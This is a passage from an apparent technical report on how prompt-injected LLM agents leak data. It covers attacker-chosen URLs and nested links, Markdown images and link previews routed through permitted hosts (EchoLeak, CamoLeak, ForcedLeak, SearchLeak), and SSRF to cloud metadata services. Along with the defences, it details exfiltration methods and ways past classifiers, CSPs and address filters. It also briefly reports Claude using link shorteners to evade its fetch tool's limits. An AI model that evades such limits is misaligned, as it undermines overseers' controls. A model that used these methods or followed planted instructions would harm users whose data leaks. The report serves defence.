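The reasoning is that an address that was already public, independently of the conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's private data. The check should also stop the abuse of open redirects on trusted sites, since an address containing newly stolen data would not be in the index. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it also covers navigation in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and navigation in Deep Research, the mode that ShadowLeak exploited.

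OpenAI's check is meant to keep an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". OpenAI doesn't promise that a page is trustworthy or free of malicious instructions. The guarantee also covers only quiet leaks, because a user who ignores the warning can still send the data.

A larger gap is that the model's choice among the indexed addresses may depend on the user's data, even though the addresses themselves do not. ZombieAgent's list would work again if the crawler had recorded every address on it. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger points out that a fairly large website or blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough for one per letter and digit. An attacker could also teach the model a code that uses thousands of pages. Rehberger described the basic trick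 in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its technical paper on the index check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

Rehberger also worries that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the check and so may not apply it. OpenAI has left out such checks before. ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps at one time lacked the earlier check on images, and Deep Research had no equivalent when Radware attacked it.

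### Anthropic's rule and the nested links

Anthropic's tool for opening web pages, web_fetch, checks where in the conversation an address came from instead of consulting an index of the web. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, lists the permitted sources: the user's messages, web search results, pages the tool has already fetched, and the results of tools that the developer runs. The tool refuses any address that Claude has made up, so an attacker can't get Claude to write a secret into an address and open it.

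The documentation still warns of "residual risk" and advises developers not to use the tool where Claude handles untrusted text alongside sensitive data. One reason is that the permitted sources can contain an attacker's text. When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison noted that many applications paste untrusted material, such as emails, into what the software treats as the user's message. A prepared list of addresses like ZombieAgent's would then count as coming from the user.

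Links in fetched pages were a bigger problem, because they let whoever owned a page decide where Claude could go next. Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, exploited this in the ordinary Claude app, which remembers facts about the user from earlier conversations. Paul first asked Claude to open a test-site address ending in Paul's name, and the tool blocked the request. Paul then gave the site a home page with 27 links, one for each letter of the alphabet and one for a hyphen. Each link led to another page with 27 links, which the server created on request, and each page's address recorded the characters chosen so far. Claude spelled out Paul's first and last name in ten requests, each to an address linked from the page it had just read.

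In that test, Paul had openly asked Claude to spell the name. To make Claude do it for an unsuspecting user, Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop behind a security check that supposedly required AI assistants to identify their users. The server received the user's name, employer and home town. Willison (2026) notes in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the site showed the fake check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who opened it in a browser would not have seen the check.

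In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb reports that Claude inferred Paul's home town from the name of a school hackathon, though Paul had never told Claude the town directly. A filter that checks outgoing requests against a list of known secrets would probably miss a fact that the user never stated.

Paul published the attack on July 9, 2026. Willison reports that Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and that it removed web_fetch's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched. The drawback for users is that Claude can no longer follow links through a site and has to find each page by searching or get its address from the user.

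Developers who build on Anthropic's API may not have the same protection. In August 2026, the documentation for the API version still listed earlier fetch results as a permitted source of web addresses.

Even the repaired rule leaves a hijacked Claude some choice over which pages it opens. If an attacker's pages appear in search results, Claude could in principle spell out stolen data by searching for the page that stands for each letter and opening it. OpenAI's design has the same gap, though the extra searches would make this one slower to use. A model may also get around such limits with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to evade limits in its fetch tool.

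### How much data a choice of address can carry

Suppose a hijacked agent may open any of N addresses that the attacker can watch. One request can then signal N different messages, two requests in order can signal N × N, and k requests can signal N multiplied by itself k times. Since b bits distinguish 2 to the power b possibilities, each request carries

log2(N) bits

With 36 addresses, that is 5.17 bits. Paul's pages, with 27 links each, carried 4.75 bits per request.

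Take as the secret a random API key of 40 characters, made up of capital letters, small letters and digits. Each character has 62 possible values, so the key contains

40 × log2(62) = 238 bits

An attacker with 36 addresses can send 5.17 bits per request, so sending 238 bits takes 47 requests. With 1,000 addresses, each request carries 9.97 bits and the attacker needs 24 requests.

These are the lowest possible numbers, and they assume that the agent converts the key exactly into the attacker's code. An agent that can run Python could do this easily, but a model working without tools might make mistakes. ZombieAgent used a simpler code that put everything in lower case and sent one character per request. It would need 40 requests to send this key and would lose the key's capitalization.

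Even so, a ban on composed addresses greatly reduces what an attacker can take. Anthropic's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If a model could fill 200 of those characters with data at six bits each, one request would carry 1,200 bits, five times as much as the key contains. An attacker with 1,000 permitted addresses would need more than 8,200 requests to send the 10 KB file that took about 70 name lookups in the earlier example. The rule makes it impractical to steal documents this way, but an attacker can still steal passwords, keys or personal details.

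### Forbidding repeat visits

Rehberger suggests on Embrace The Red that an agent should not visit the same full address more than once in a session. An attacker who has set up one address for each letter could then receive each letter only once per session.

The effect on 36 addresses is large. The agent can visit any number of them in any order, but never the same one twice. The number of possible sequences is very close to e × 36!, where e is about 2.718 and 36! is the number of ways to arrange all 36 addresses. This gives

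log2(e × 36!) = about 140 bits

That is nearly 100 bits short of the key, however long the session lasts. But the limit depends on the number of addresses, which the attacker controls by choosing how many pages to publish.

| Permitted addresses | Bits per request, repeats allowed | Requests needed for the 238-bit key, repeats allowed | Most the agent can send without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5.17 | 47 | about 140 bits |
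| 360 | 8.49 | 29 | about 2,545 bits |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 24 | over 8,500 bits |

An attacker needs only 54 addresses to extract the whole key without repeating one. With 1,000 addresses, the attack takes 24 requests with or without the rule against repeats, because the agent uses so few of the addresses that avoiding repeats hardly narrows its choice.

An attacker can avoid repeat visits by giving each character a different address in each position. ZombieAgent already did this within each block of ten characters, so an "a" in first place and an "a" in second place had different addresses. Extending the scheme to all 40 positions in the key, with 62 possible characters in each, would take 2,480 addresses, and a script can publish that many pages in minutes. Under OpenAI's rule, the attacker would also have to get the crawler to record the addresses, which takes time and may not fully succeed.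 Paul's nested links needed no advance preparation because the server created a new address for every choice, so a ban on repeat visits would not have blocked any request in that attack.

The 140 bits that can leak despite the rule with 36 addresses are also enough for many secrets. dyb estimates that Paul's attack sent about 143 bits in roughly 30 requests, counting every letter as equally likely. Real names and towns are much more predictable than random letters, so an efficient code would need fewer bits for them.

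### Caching, rate limits and session limits

Rehberger also suggests caching pages for at least a few minutes, so that the tool keeps a copy of each page it fetches and uses the copy if the agent requests the page again. The attacker's server then doesn't receive the repeat request, so the calculation above also applies to caching for as long as the copy lasts. Anthropic's tool does cache pages, but to save time and avoid redundant requests, and according to the documentation this behaviour may change. Newer versions of the tool let developers turn the cache off.

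A cache of this kind still sends the first request for each page to the site, and an attacker with enough pages can extract data from those requests alone. If the tool instead reads only copies that a crawler made beforehand, the site receives no request when the agent chooses a page, so the attacker learns nothing from the choice. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, notes that OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts outgoing requests, relies on such cached content.

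Rate limits only slow the leak. At one request per minute, a thirty-minute Deep Research run could still send 155 bits with 36 addresses to choose from, or 299 bits with 1,000, which is enough for the whole key. A stricter limit would interfere with the agent's work, which is to read many pages.

A cap on the total number of web requests is more useful, because it limits the leak to the number of requests times log2(N). Halving the number of requests halves the leak. To get the same reduction by restricting the choice of addresses, a developer would have to cut 1,000 addresses to about 32. Anthropic's tool has a setting for this cap but no default, so there is no limit unless the developer sets one. The cap applies to each API request separately, so an application has to keep its own count of web requests to limit a conversation that spans many API requests.

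Counting requests within one conversation may not be enough either. ZombieAgent's stored instruction ran again in every new chat, so an attacker limited to 140 bits per session could collect the 238-bit key in two sessions. A cap meant to protect a long-lived secret therefore has to count requests across all of a user's sessions.

A cap also cannot protect very short secrets unless it is close to zero. Five requests, each to one of 1,000 addresses, carry nearly 50 bits, which is more than enough to encode a ten-digit phone number. If each address stands for a different medical diagnosis, a single request reveals the user's diagnosis.

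dyb suggests monitoring for the pattern in Paul's attack, a rapid series of requests to one host in which each address is one character longer than the last. This would have caught the attack as Paul built it, but an attacker could give every link a random name of fixed length and keep a record on the server of which letter each name stands for. dyb also proposes letting the agent follow links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. That would keep an unfamiliar site found through a search from offering Claude a chain of links, but it wouldn't help a user who asks about the coffee shop by its address.

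## Images, links and previews in the application's output

Gateways and address rules don't cover requests from the programs that display an LLM application's output. The user's browser, mail client or chat program may fetch an image or preview a link as soon as it appears, so even a model without tools can leak data this way.

### From an image reference to a server log

Chat applications often display the model's output as Markdown, a notation for formatting text. A Markdown image has a short description and a web address. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains how Johann Rehberger used such an image in 2023 to steal data from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page the user had open.

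The attacker first plants text on the page, for example in a reader's comment or an advertisement. This text hijacks the model and makes it write an image reference whose address points to the attacker's server and ends with an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, including any passwords. The application converts the reference into an HTML image tag, and the browser requests the picture from that address. The attacker's server logs the full address, as web servers normally do, so the attacker can read the data in the log even if the server never returns a picture.

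In Rehberger's demonstration, the image appeared a couple of messages after the hijack, so a user would have had little reason to connect it with the page.

### Links and previews

A link can carry data in its address just as an image can, but an attacker normally receives the data only if the user clicks. Researchers therefore call the image attack "zero-click" and the link attack "one-click". The user has a chance to notice something wrong before clicking, but not a very good one, because the visible text of a link can hide its address.

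When a message contains a link, many messaging programs or their companies' servers automatically fetch the page to show a preview with its title and a thumbnail. The security company PromptArmor points out in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* that this request reveals as much to the attacker as a click would. An agent's message can therefore leak data as soon as it arrives, even if the user never clicks the link.

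PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent often used through messaging apps, was exposed in this way under its default settings for Telegram. Users can turn the previews off in OpenClaw's configuration file. But agent developers generally depend on the messaging company to offer such a setting, and PromptArmor would like these companies to offer it for individual chats and channels.

### Four ways to control what the output loads

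The simplest control is to remove external images from the model's output before displaying it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how the Gemini assistant uses a sanitiser, a program that removes unsafe formatting, to find images with external addresses and avoid rendering them. A sanitiser has to handle every notation that the display software would turn into an image, and it has to run before the browser receives the text.

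A Content Security Policy (CSP) can list the hosts from which a page may load images, and the browser makes no image request to any other host. The browser checks the request itself, so the notation the model uses for the image doesn't matter. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat with a new policy that allowed images only from a few hosts under bing.com. By June 15, 2023, about ten weeks after Rehberger's report, the attack no longer worked.

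If a permitted host redirects the browser, the browser checks the new host too, so an open redirect doesn't defeat the policy. But the browser can't check requests that a permitted host makes from its own servers. The image rule also doesn't cover links the user clicks, and the policy has no effect in a mail client or phone app that doesn't enforce it.

Sites that need to show outside images can use an image proxy that refuses addresses composed by the model. GitHub's proxy, Camo, fetches outside images so that the user's browser contacts only GitHub. According to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, when someone submits text with an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a Camo address that includes a signature, a code computed with a secret key. Camo checks the signature before it fetches anything. A hijacked model doesn't have the key, so it can't produce a valid signature for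 a new address that contains stolen data.

Legit Security got around this in June 2025 by having GitHub sign the addresses in advance. Its researcher obtained one signed address for each letter and symbol and put the list in a hidden comment on a proposed code change. When another user asked GitHub's Copilot Chat about the change, the assistant spelled out text from that user's private projects using one transparent single-pixel image per character. Radware used the same method against ChatGPT a few months later, with its own prepared list of web addresses.

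This method sends only one character per image, but an answer can contain many images. The researcher extracted the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. By August 14, GitHub had turned off all images in Copilot Chat, which fixed the problem. The signature had shown only that GitHub had processed an address, and GitHub would also process an attacker's. A proxy would protect even less if the application automatically signed every image in the model's answers, because it would then sign addresses containing stolen data.

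An application can keep a list of trusted link targets and remove all other links from its output. Google instead removes links that its Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* argues that an attacker can register a new domain that Safe Browsing doesn't yet flag. Embrace The Red reports that Colab, Google's service for writing and running code in a browser, sends links through a confirmation page. The user must then decide whether to continue, and may not realise that the address contains private data.

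### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files, had several of these controls, but in January 2025 the security company Aim Labs found a way past all of them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published accounts. The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711.

The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves emails and files that seem relevant, including the attacker's email, even if the employee hasn't opened it.

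The first control was a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect injected instructions. Aim Labs worded the email like a colleague's request to its human recipient, and the classifier did not block it. Aim Labs also included an instruction not to mention the email in the answer, so Copilot never showed the employee where the instructions came from.

Copilot then wrote a link with confidential data in its address. A second control, a filter on the output, removed Markdown links before the user saw them, but only those with the address directly after the link's text. Markdown also lets a link contain a label, with the address next to that label further down. The filter missed links written this way, so the attacker could already obtain data if the employee clicked one.

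To avoid needing a click, Aim Labs had Copilot write an image in the same labelled notation. The browser tried to load the image immediately, but the third control, Microsoft's CSP, didn't list the attacker's host, so the browser blocked the request.

The last step used a host that the policy allowed. Microsoft Teams has a preview service that accepts a web address and fetches whatever is there. Aim Labs had Copilot write an image address that pointed to this service and contained the attacker's address and the stolen data. The browser allowed the request because it went to Microsoft. The Teams service then requested the attacker's address, and the data arrived in the attacker's log. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

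Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11. It said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. That claim is hard to reconcile with Rehberger's attack on Bing Chat two years earlier, which also needed no click and sent private text to an outside server. EchoLeak is more informative because Microsoft had added defences by then, and the attack shows how well each one worked. The classifier and the link filter failed against a change of wording or notation. The CSP stopped the attack until Aim Labs found a permitted host that would forward a request.

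Reddy and Gujral advise a stricter policy that permits only the application's own hosts, without wildcards, and only those it needs. The last condition matters most, because the Teams service belonged to Microsoft and so a rule based on ownership alone would have allowed it. They also recommend a proxy that accepts only signed addresses with an expiry time. Their table rates a strict CSP and a signed proxy as effective against both the automatic image request and the forwarding host. They attribute these ratings to "our tests" but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the table is only a reasoned guess.

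### The same gap a year later

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the vulnerability the number CVE-2026-42824 on June 4, 2026 and rated it critical. The victim had to click once on a genuine microsoft.com link that contained a search query. Copilot followed the query's text as instructions, so the attacker didn't need to plant an email. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line, which can contain a login code, into an image address.

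Microsoft also tried to prevent this by wrapping Copilot's answer in code formatting, which makes a browser show HTML as plain text instead of acting on it. But it added the wrapping only when the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers while it is still writing them, so the browser found the image tag and sent the request before the wrapping took effect. Varonis, a data security company, concludes that applications have to sanitise output at the moment they display it.

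The CSP could still have stopped the request, but it permitted every host under bing.com. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture, and Bing's servers fetch the picture from that address. As in EchoLeak, the browser contacted a permitted Microsoft host, which passed the data to the attacker. Microsoft's 2023 policy for Bing Chat had also permitted www.bing.com.

Varonis advises operators to check their lists for any host that fetches addresses supplied by users. This is a better test than who owns the host, though a large company may struggle to apply it to every service under a domain as broad as bing.com. Listing exact hosts and paths would leave less to check. Microsoft has patched SearchLeak, but on December 5, 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more ways to attack Copilot, together named ReLeak.

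### Permitted hosts that an attacker can own or use

An attacker who can buy a permitted host's domain can receive data there directly, without needing the host to forward it. Salesforce's agent product, Agentforce, had this problem. The Hacker News (2025) covers the attack, which the security company Noma named ForcedLeak.

Many companies put a Salesforce form on their website for sales enquiries. Researchers at Noma hid instructions in the form's description field, which accepts up to 42,000 characters according to Varonis. When an employee asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent also followed the hidden instructions, retrieved other customers' contact details and wrote them into an image address. Salesforce's content security policy (CSP) should have blocked the image, but the policy still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain for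 $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, and received the data there.

Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output. The new list also covers links, which closes a second route, but it can go out of date as the old one did. The entry that failed was presumably correct when Salesforce added it. An operator has to check regularly that each listed domain still belongs to the expected owner, and delete those the application no longer uses.

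In the email program Superhuman, the permitted host was docs.google.com. Google still controlled it, but PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* shows that this didn't prevent exfiltration, because anyone can create a Google Form on that host and read the answers. Opening a web address that contains the answers is enough to submit a form. PromptArmor planted an email that made Superhuman's assistant write such an address as an image. The user's browser then requested the image, which submitted the contents of the user's emails to PromptArmor's form.

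The user had only asked for a summary of recent mail and never opened the malicious message. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails, and in another test PromptArmor obtained the full text of several. An image address can hold far more than the one character per request that Legit Security got through GitHub's proxy. Documents can therefore still leak under a policy that restricts only the host and not the whole address.

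PromptArmor reported the flaw late on Friday, December 5, 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed an initial fix on Tuesday. Superhuman Go, a related product, was easier to attack because it loaded images directly from the attacker's domain.

The Google Forms route worked again a few months later in OpenAI's Codex, after an update extended the coding agent to everyday tasks such as sorting email. According to *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, PromptArmor reported the flaw on April 21, 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it. An agent can also upload stolen files to a permitted service itself, but here the browser sent the data, so limiting the agent's own tools would have had no effect.

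### A message to the user's own inbox

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that carries out longer tasks with the user's files, mail and Teams messages. Microsoft's documentation says it asks permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May 2026, found that Cowork sent these messages without asking if the recipient was the user, and that users couldn't change this.

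This exception left a way to leak data, even though only the user receives the message, because Outlook and Teams load outside images in messages. Opening the message could therefore contact an attacker's server. Cowork could also create download links that anyone could use without logging in. The hijacked agent put such links into image addresses and sent them to the user in a Teams message. When the user opened Teams, the attacker received the links and could download the files. A short link gave access to an entire file, so the length of an image address didn't limit how much data the attacker could take.

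PromptArmor planted the instructions in five of the 81 lines of a skill, a file of directions that a user can add to the agent, perhaps after finding it online. The attack worked in all five trials, and it also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, then one of the latest models. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the attack didn't depend on luck.

Administrators can prevent the agent from creating the links by blocking downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage service, but users can then open the affected files only in a browser, not in programs such as Word or Excel. A less disruptive fix would be for Microsoft to remove external images from messages the agent writes, or to require approval for all such messages. Approval would help only if the user could see the image addresses. In PromptArmor's test, Cowork's record of its actions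 never showed the contents of the message.

### Log viewers

An application can block a malicious answer and still leak its contents later, when a developer views the log. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrates this with a mock banking tool that checks customers' identities. A poisoned web source made the model write an image address containing a customer's passport and financial details. A second model recognised the answer as malicious, and the tool never displayed it.

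The tool also flagged the conversation for review. When a developer opened it in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer rendered the answer as Markdown, including images, so the developer's browser sent the customer's details to the attacker. The bank's sanitiser or CSP could not have prevented this, because the log viewer was OpenAI's web page. Even an application that showed users only plain text was exposed. Removing an image can leave an oddly empty answer, which a user may mark as bad. That can also lead a developer to open the log.

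PromptArmor found the same weakness in several of OpenAI's pages for building and testing agents. It reported the weakness on November 17, 2025, and the outside company that screens such reports for OpenAI closed the report on December 4 as not applicable. OpenAI says it hadn't seen the report. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after PromptArmor published its findings. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI reopened the report and said a fix was under way.

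Developers can protect the tools they run themselves by treating every page that displays model output, including support dashboards and test environments, as part of the application. If a log viewer belongs to another company, they can only block external images in their staff's browsers or ask that company to display the output as plain text.

### Whether vendors call it a vulnerability

In 2023, Rehberger reported the same image vulnerability to Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat within months, but according to Embrace The Red, OpenAI initially showed little interest in a fix.

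Microsoft's position varies with the product. It treated EchoLeak and SearchLeak as vulnerabilities, but in November 2025 it rejected Checkmarx's report that Copilot Chat could leak a developer's API key through an image. Microsoft replied that the attack required "multiple non-default user actions", didn't work reliably, and came with warnings, and that it assumes users review and trust the code they choose to run. The last argument is weak because, according to Checkmarx, the attack can start from an online article. Public lists of vulnerabilities are therefore an incomplete guide for operators to which products leak data through images.

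Google restricts images more tightly than links in Gemini's output. The Gemini sanitiser blocks all outside images, even those not known to be malicious, and Google says image attacks like EchoLeak therefore don't apply. The security company Tenable observed that Gemini filtered images and sent links through a google.com address. But when Checkmarx reported in October 2025 that a user could still leak data by clicking a link, Google closed the report after four days as infeasible to fix. An assistant that searches the web has to give people links, and no fixed list of allowed addresses could cover all the useful ones. Checking links against an index of public pages, as OpenAI does for its agents, might still catch addresses that contain private data.

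Google didn't apply the same rule to images everywhere. In November 2025, Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, quoted a researcher who had reported an image leak in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Google had marked the report as "intended behavior", though its page for security researchers listed data exfiltration in Antigravity as a known issue that it was working to fix. In June 2026, Odson and Morris, in *Faking the Pipeline*, published an attack in which Antigravity still loaded an outside image whose address contained an API key.

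## Internal services and cloud credentials

A company's network usually contains databases, administration panels and monitoring systems that outsiders can't reach. Some of them require no password because their designers assumed that anyone able to connect could be trusted. An LLM application on the same network may be able to connect to these systems, so an attacker who hijacks the application can use it to access them. The gateway rules described earlier don't prevent this if they cover only traffic to the internet.

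### Requests from inside the network

Server-side request forgery is older than language models. A typical victim is a website that fetches a picture from whatever address a visitor enters. If the visitor enters the address of an internal administration page, the web server requests that page from inside the network and may show it to the visitor. Attackers often try 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which a machine uses to contact itself. Programs that accept connections only from their own machine often don't check who sent a request.

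On a rented cloud machine, the most valuable target is usually the metadata service, which the cloud provider runs at the address 169.254.169.254. It gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for other cloud services, as well as the machine's configuration, so developers don't have to store passwords in their code. In the older version of Amazon's service, a plain GET request is enough to obtain the credentials, so an attacker only has to make some program on the machine send one.

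### When a model writes the request

In a conventional attack, the attacker has to find an input that the server turns into a web request and work out its format. Lan and colleagues argue that a model makes the attack more powerful because the attacker can describe the goal in plain language, and the model chooses the tool and fills in its parameters. The same text might then work on applications with different tools. Lan and colleagues didn't test this on internal services.

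In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tested attacks on internal services. They built TicketOracle, a concert-ticket chatbot whose model has one tool, which sends a GET request to any address. An administration service on the same machine holds user records and accepts only local connections. In April 2026, they tried each attack ten times on each of seven models.

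When the attacker typed the request into the chat, Llama 3.3 70B complied in all 40 trials across four kinds of attack, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never complied. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused to probe the machine's ports, but it revealed user records in seven of ten trials and made an unauthorised change, such as deleting a user, in all ten. The attacker supplied the exact address every time, so the trials didn't test whether a model would find an internal service from a vague description.

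Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian then put a list of permitted addresses in the system prompt and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack. They also planted a concert review claiming that the list now included the internal address, and waited for an ordinary user to ask about the concert. After the list was added, Llama went from fetching the user records in six of ten trials to fetching them in all ten, while GPT-oss 120B went from five to none. The other five models never fetched the records because of the review.

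Llama clearly did not follow a list that existed only in its prompt. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the list amplified the attack on Llama, but that is doubtful because they also added text to the review to get past the list, and they ran each set of ten trials in a single conversation, where earlier answers could have influenced later ones.

They recommend having the application's code build the address. The model names a concert, and the code checks that the concert exists and chooses which service to contact. An attacker who controls the model can then ask about the wrong concert but can't supply an address.

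### From planted text to a stolen credential

An attacker could steal cloud credentials by planting text that describes the metadata address as documentation the agent needs to read. The agent fetches the address, and the tool returns the credential into the model's context like the text of any other page. The agent then follows another instruction in the planted text and sends the credential to the attacker by whatever route is open. The attacker can use the credential from their own computer, outside the control of the agent's gateway.

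In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed that the fetching step is realistic in coding agents. Their auditing tool found 44 vulnerabilities in five popular open-source agents, including an SSRF flaw in Aider that was exploitable with Aider's safeguards in place. They counted a vulnerability only after triggering it in a running agent, which matters because automated scans can exaggerate the problem. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser examined the code of MCP servers and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities AI had identified were exploitable.

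A sandbox that blocks outside traffic can still leak credentials through its output. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes a test of AWS AgentCore, the service whose sandbox let name lookups out. Inside the sandbox, Sonrai's code read credentials from the metadata address and printed them as ordinary output. The sandbox couldn't contact most AWS services, but the credentials worked from outside it.

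AWS had tried to block access to the metadata service with a filter that rejected code containing the service's address or part of its path. Sonrai got past the filter by writing the address in pieces. AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting the permissions attached to the sandbox. It then published *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that any code running in the virtual machine can obtain the credentials in any network mode.

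Sonrai's attacker had permission to run code in the sandbox and could read the output directly. An attacker who had hijacked another person's agent would need a way to get the credential out, and could use the name lookups that Unit 42 found in the same sandbox. Sending a 1,000-character credential would take 23 lookups at 45 bytes each, the amount in BeyondTrust's demonstration.

A stolen credential can also expose far more data than the agent has read. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a test on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running agents. The researchers deployed an agent with a malicious tool that requested credentials from Google's metadata service. With those credentials, they could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download restricted software images belonging to Google.

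Some attacks don't need to send anything out. In TicketOracle, a single GET request to the administration service deleted a user. Blocking all internet traffic would not have prevented this.

### Grafana's MCP server

Grafana is a widely used program for charting a company's metrics and logs, and its MCP server lets an AI assistant query it. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026), an advisory from July 15, concerns a request header that set which host the server contacted. An attacker could put another host in the header, and the server would send its Grafana access token there. Grafana Labs fixed this in version 0.17.1.

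That fix kept the token from going to the wrong host, but the server still contacted any host the caller named. Fogel (2026), a Pillar Security researcher who reported the flaw on August 2, writes in *Valid, But Never Issued* that the caller could also choose the request's method, body and headers, and read the response. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026) confirms that a caller could reach internal services, loopback addresses and metadata services. It rates the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10 and lists 1.1.0 as the fixed version.

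The server also didn't authenticate its callers. It required a session identifier but accepted any value in the right format, even one the caller had made up. Version 1.1.0 added authentication, but operators have to turn it on.

Fogel tested the attack only on simulated targets, and not every installation could have reached a metadata service. It is also unclear whether planted text alone could have exploited the flaw, because the attack depended on a header in the connection to the server, and a model normally fills in only a tool's arguments. An agent able to run its own code could have sent that header.

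### Other tools that accept an address

The same mistake has appeared in several assistants. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* describes a flaw in custom GPTs, whose builders can enter the address of an outside API. Security engineer Jacob Krut used this setting to query the metadata service of Microsoft Azure and could obtain an access token for ChatGPT's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and patched it quickly. In January 2026, the public vulnerability database GCVE (2026) listed a similar flaw in LibreChat, an open-source ChatGPT clone. By default, LibreChat did not restrict which services its agents could contact, so they could access internal ones.

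Tools that don't look like web browsers can also be vulnerable. Bishop Fox describes Microsoft's MarkItDown MCP server, which converts documents to Markdown and accepted any address as the document's location, including the metadata address. CloudSEK found the same weakness in a tool for downloading audio. An operator therefore has to check every tool that takes an address as input.

In the ChatGPT, Grafana, AgentCore and Vertex AI cases, the researchers chose the internal address instead of using planted text to make a model choose it. These cases show what a vulnerable application could reach. Evidence that planted text can trigger such requests comes mostly from laboratory tests.

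### Network segments

Operators can divide an internal network into segments separated by firewalls and put the LLM application in a segment from which it can reach only the services its task requires. For example, an application that needs the product database might have no route to the payroll system. RAND lists segmentation as a separate control against server-side request forgery (SSRF).

A firewall between network segments can't block requests to the loopback address, because these never leave the machine. Requests to the metadata service usually don't pass through the company's firewall either, since the cloud provider answers them directly. The operator has to block both kinds of request in the sandbox or on the machine.

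### Checking addresses after name resolution

A tool that has to open public websites can refuse private network, loopback and metadata addresses. It has to look up each domain name and check the resulting IP address, not just the text of the URL, because an attacker can register an ordinary-looking domain and point its DNS record to the metadata address 169.254.169.254.

Even then, an attacker can get past the check if the tool looks up the name, approves the result, and passes the name to a software library that looks it up again before connecting. The attacker's DNS server can return a harmless public address the first time and an internal one the second time, a trick called DNS rebinding. To reduce the risk, Fogel recommends checking the address again when the tool connects. A tool can also avoid the second lookup by connecting to the numerical address it has just checked. It has to repeat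 the check after every redirect.

The check also has to recognise every way of writing an internal address. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) describes an MCP server, auth-fetch-mcp, that would fetch cloud credentials from the metadata address and return them to the caller. Version 3.0.1 had a check for private addresses, but GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Auth-Fetch-Mcp package* reports a way around it. An address in IPv6, the newer internet address system, can contain an IPv4 address such as 127.0.0.1, the loopback address. The server's software converted this notation to hexadecimal before the check, which then did not recognise the loopback address.

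Standard software libraries don't solve this problem completely. GCVE (2026) lists a flaw in a program that relied mainly on the Go programming language's built-in tests for private addresses, which missed several IPv6 formats that can lead to internal machines on some networks. For tools that need only a few known services, an allowlist makes it unnecessary to anticipate every format, and Fogel prefers one for Grafana's server.

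### Authenticated access to the metadata service

Amazon's newer metadata service requires a program to obtain a session token with a PUT request, then include the token in a header when requesting credentials. A tool that can send only simple GET requests, like TicketOracle's, can't get the token.

Unit 42 found that AgentCore still accepted plain GET requests, so an SSRF flaw in a customer's agent could have exposed the agent's credentials. On February 14, 2026, AWS began requiring the newer method for newly deployed agents and let customers turn off the old one on existing agents.

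This protection fails if the tool lets an attacker choose the method and headers. Fogel completed both steps through Grafana's server against a simulated metadata service. An agent that can run code can do the same, and Unit 42 notes that the version makes no real difference in a sandbox built to run code. For such agents, the operator needs to block the metadata address completely or limit the credentials behind it to very little access. NVIDIA's red team recommends starting the sandbox with no credentials, or almost none, and adding only those the task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens from a separate program.

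### A separate identity for the agent

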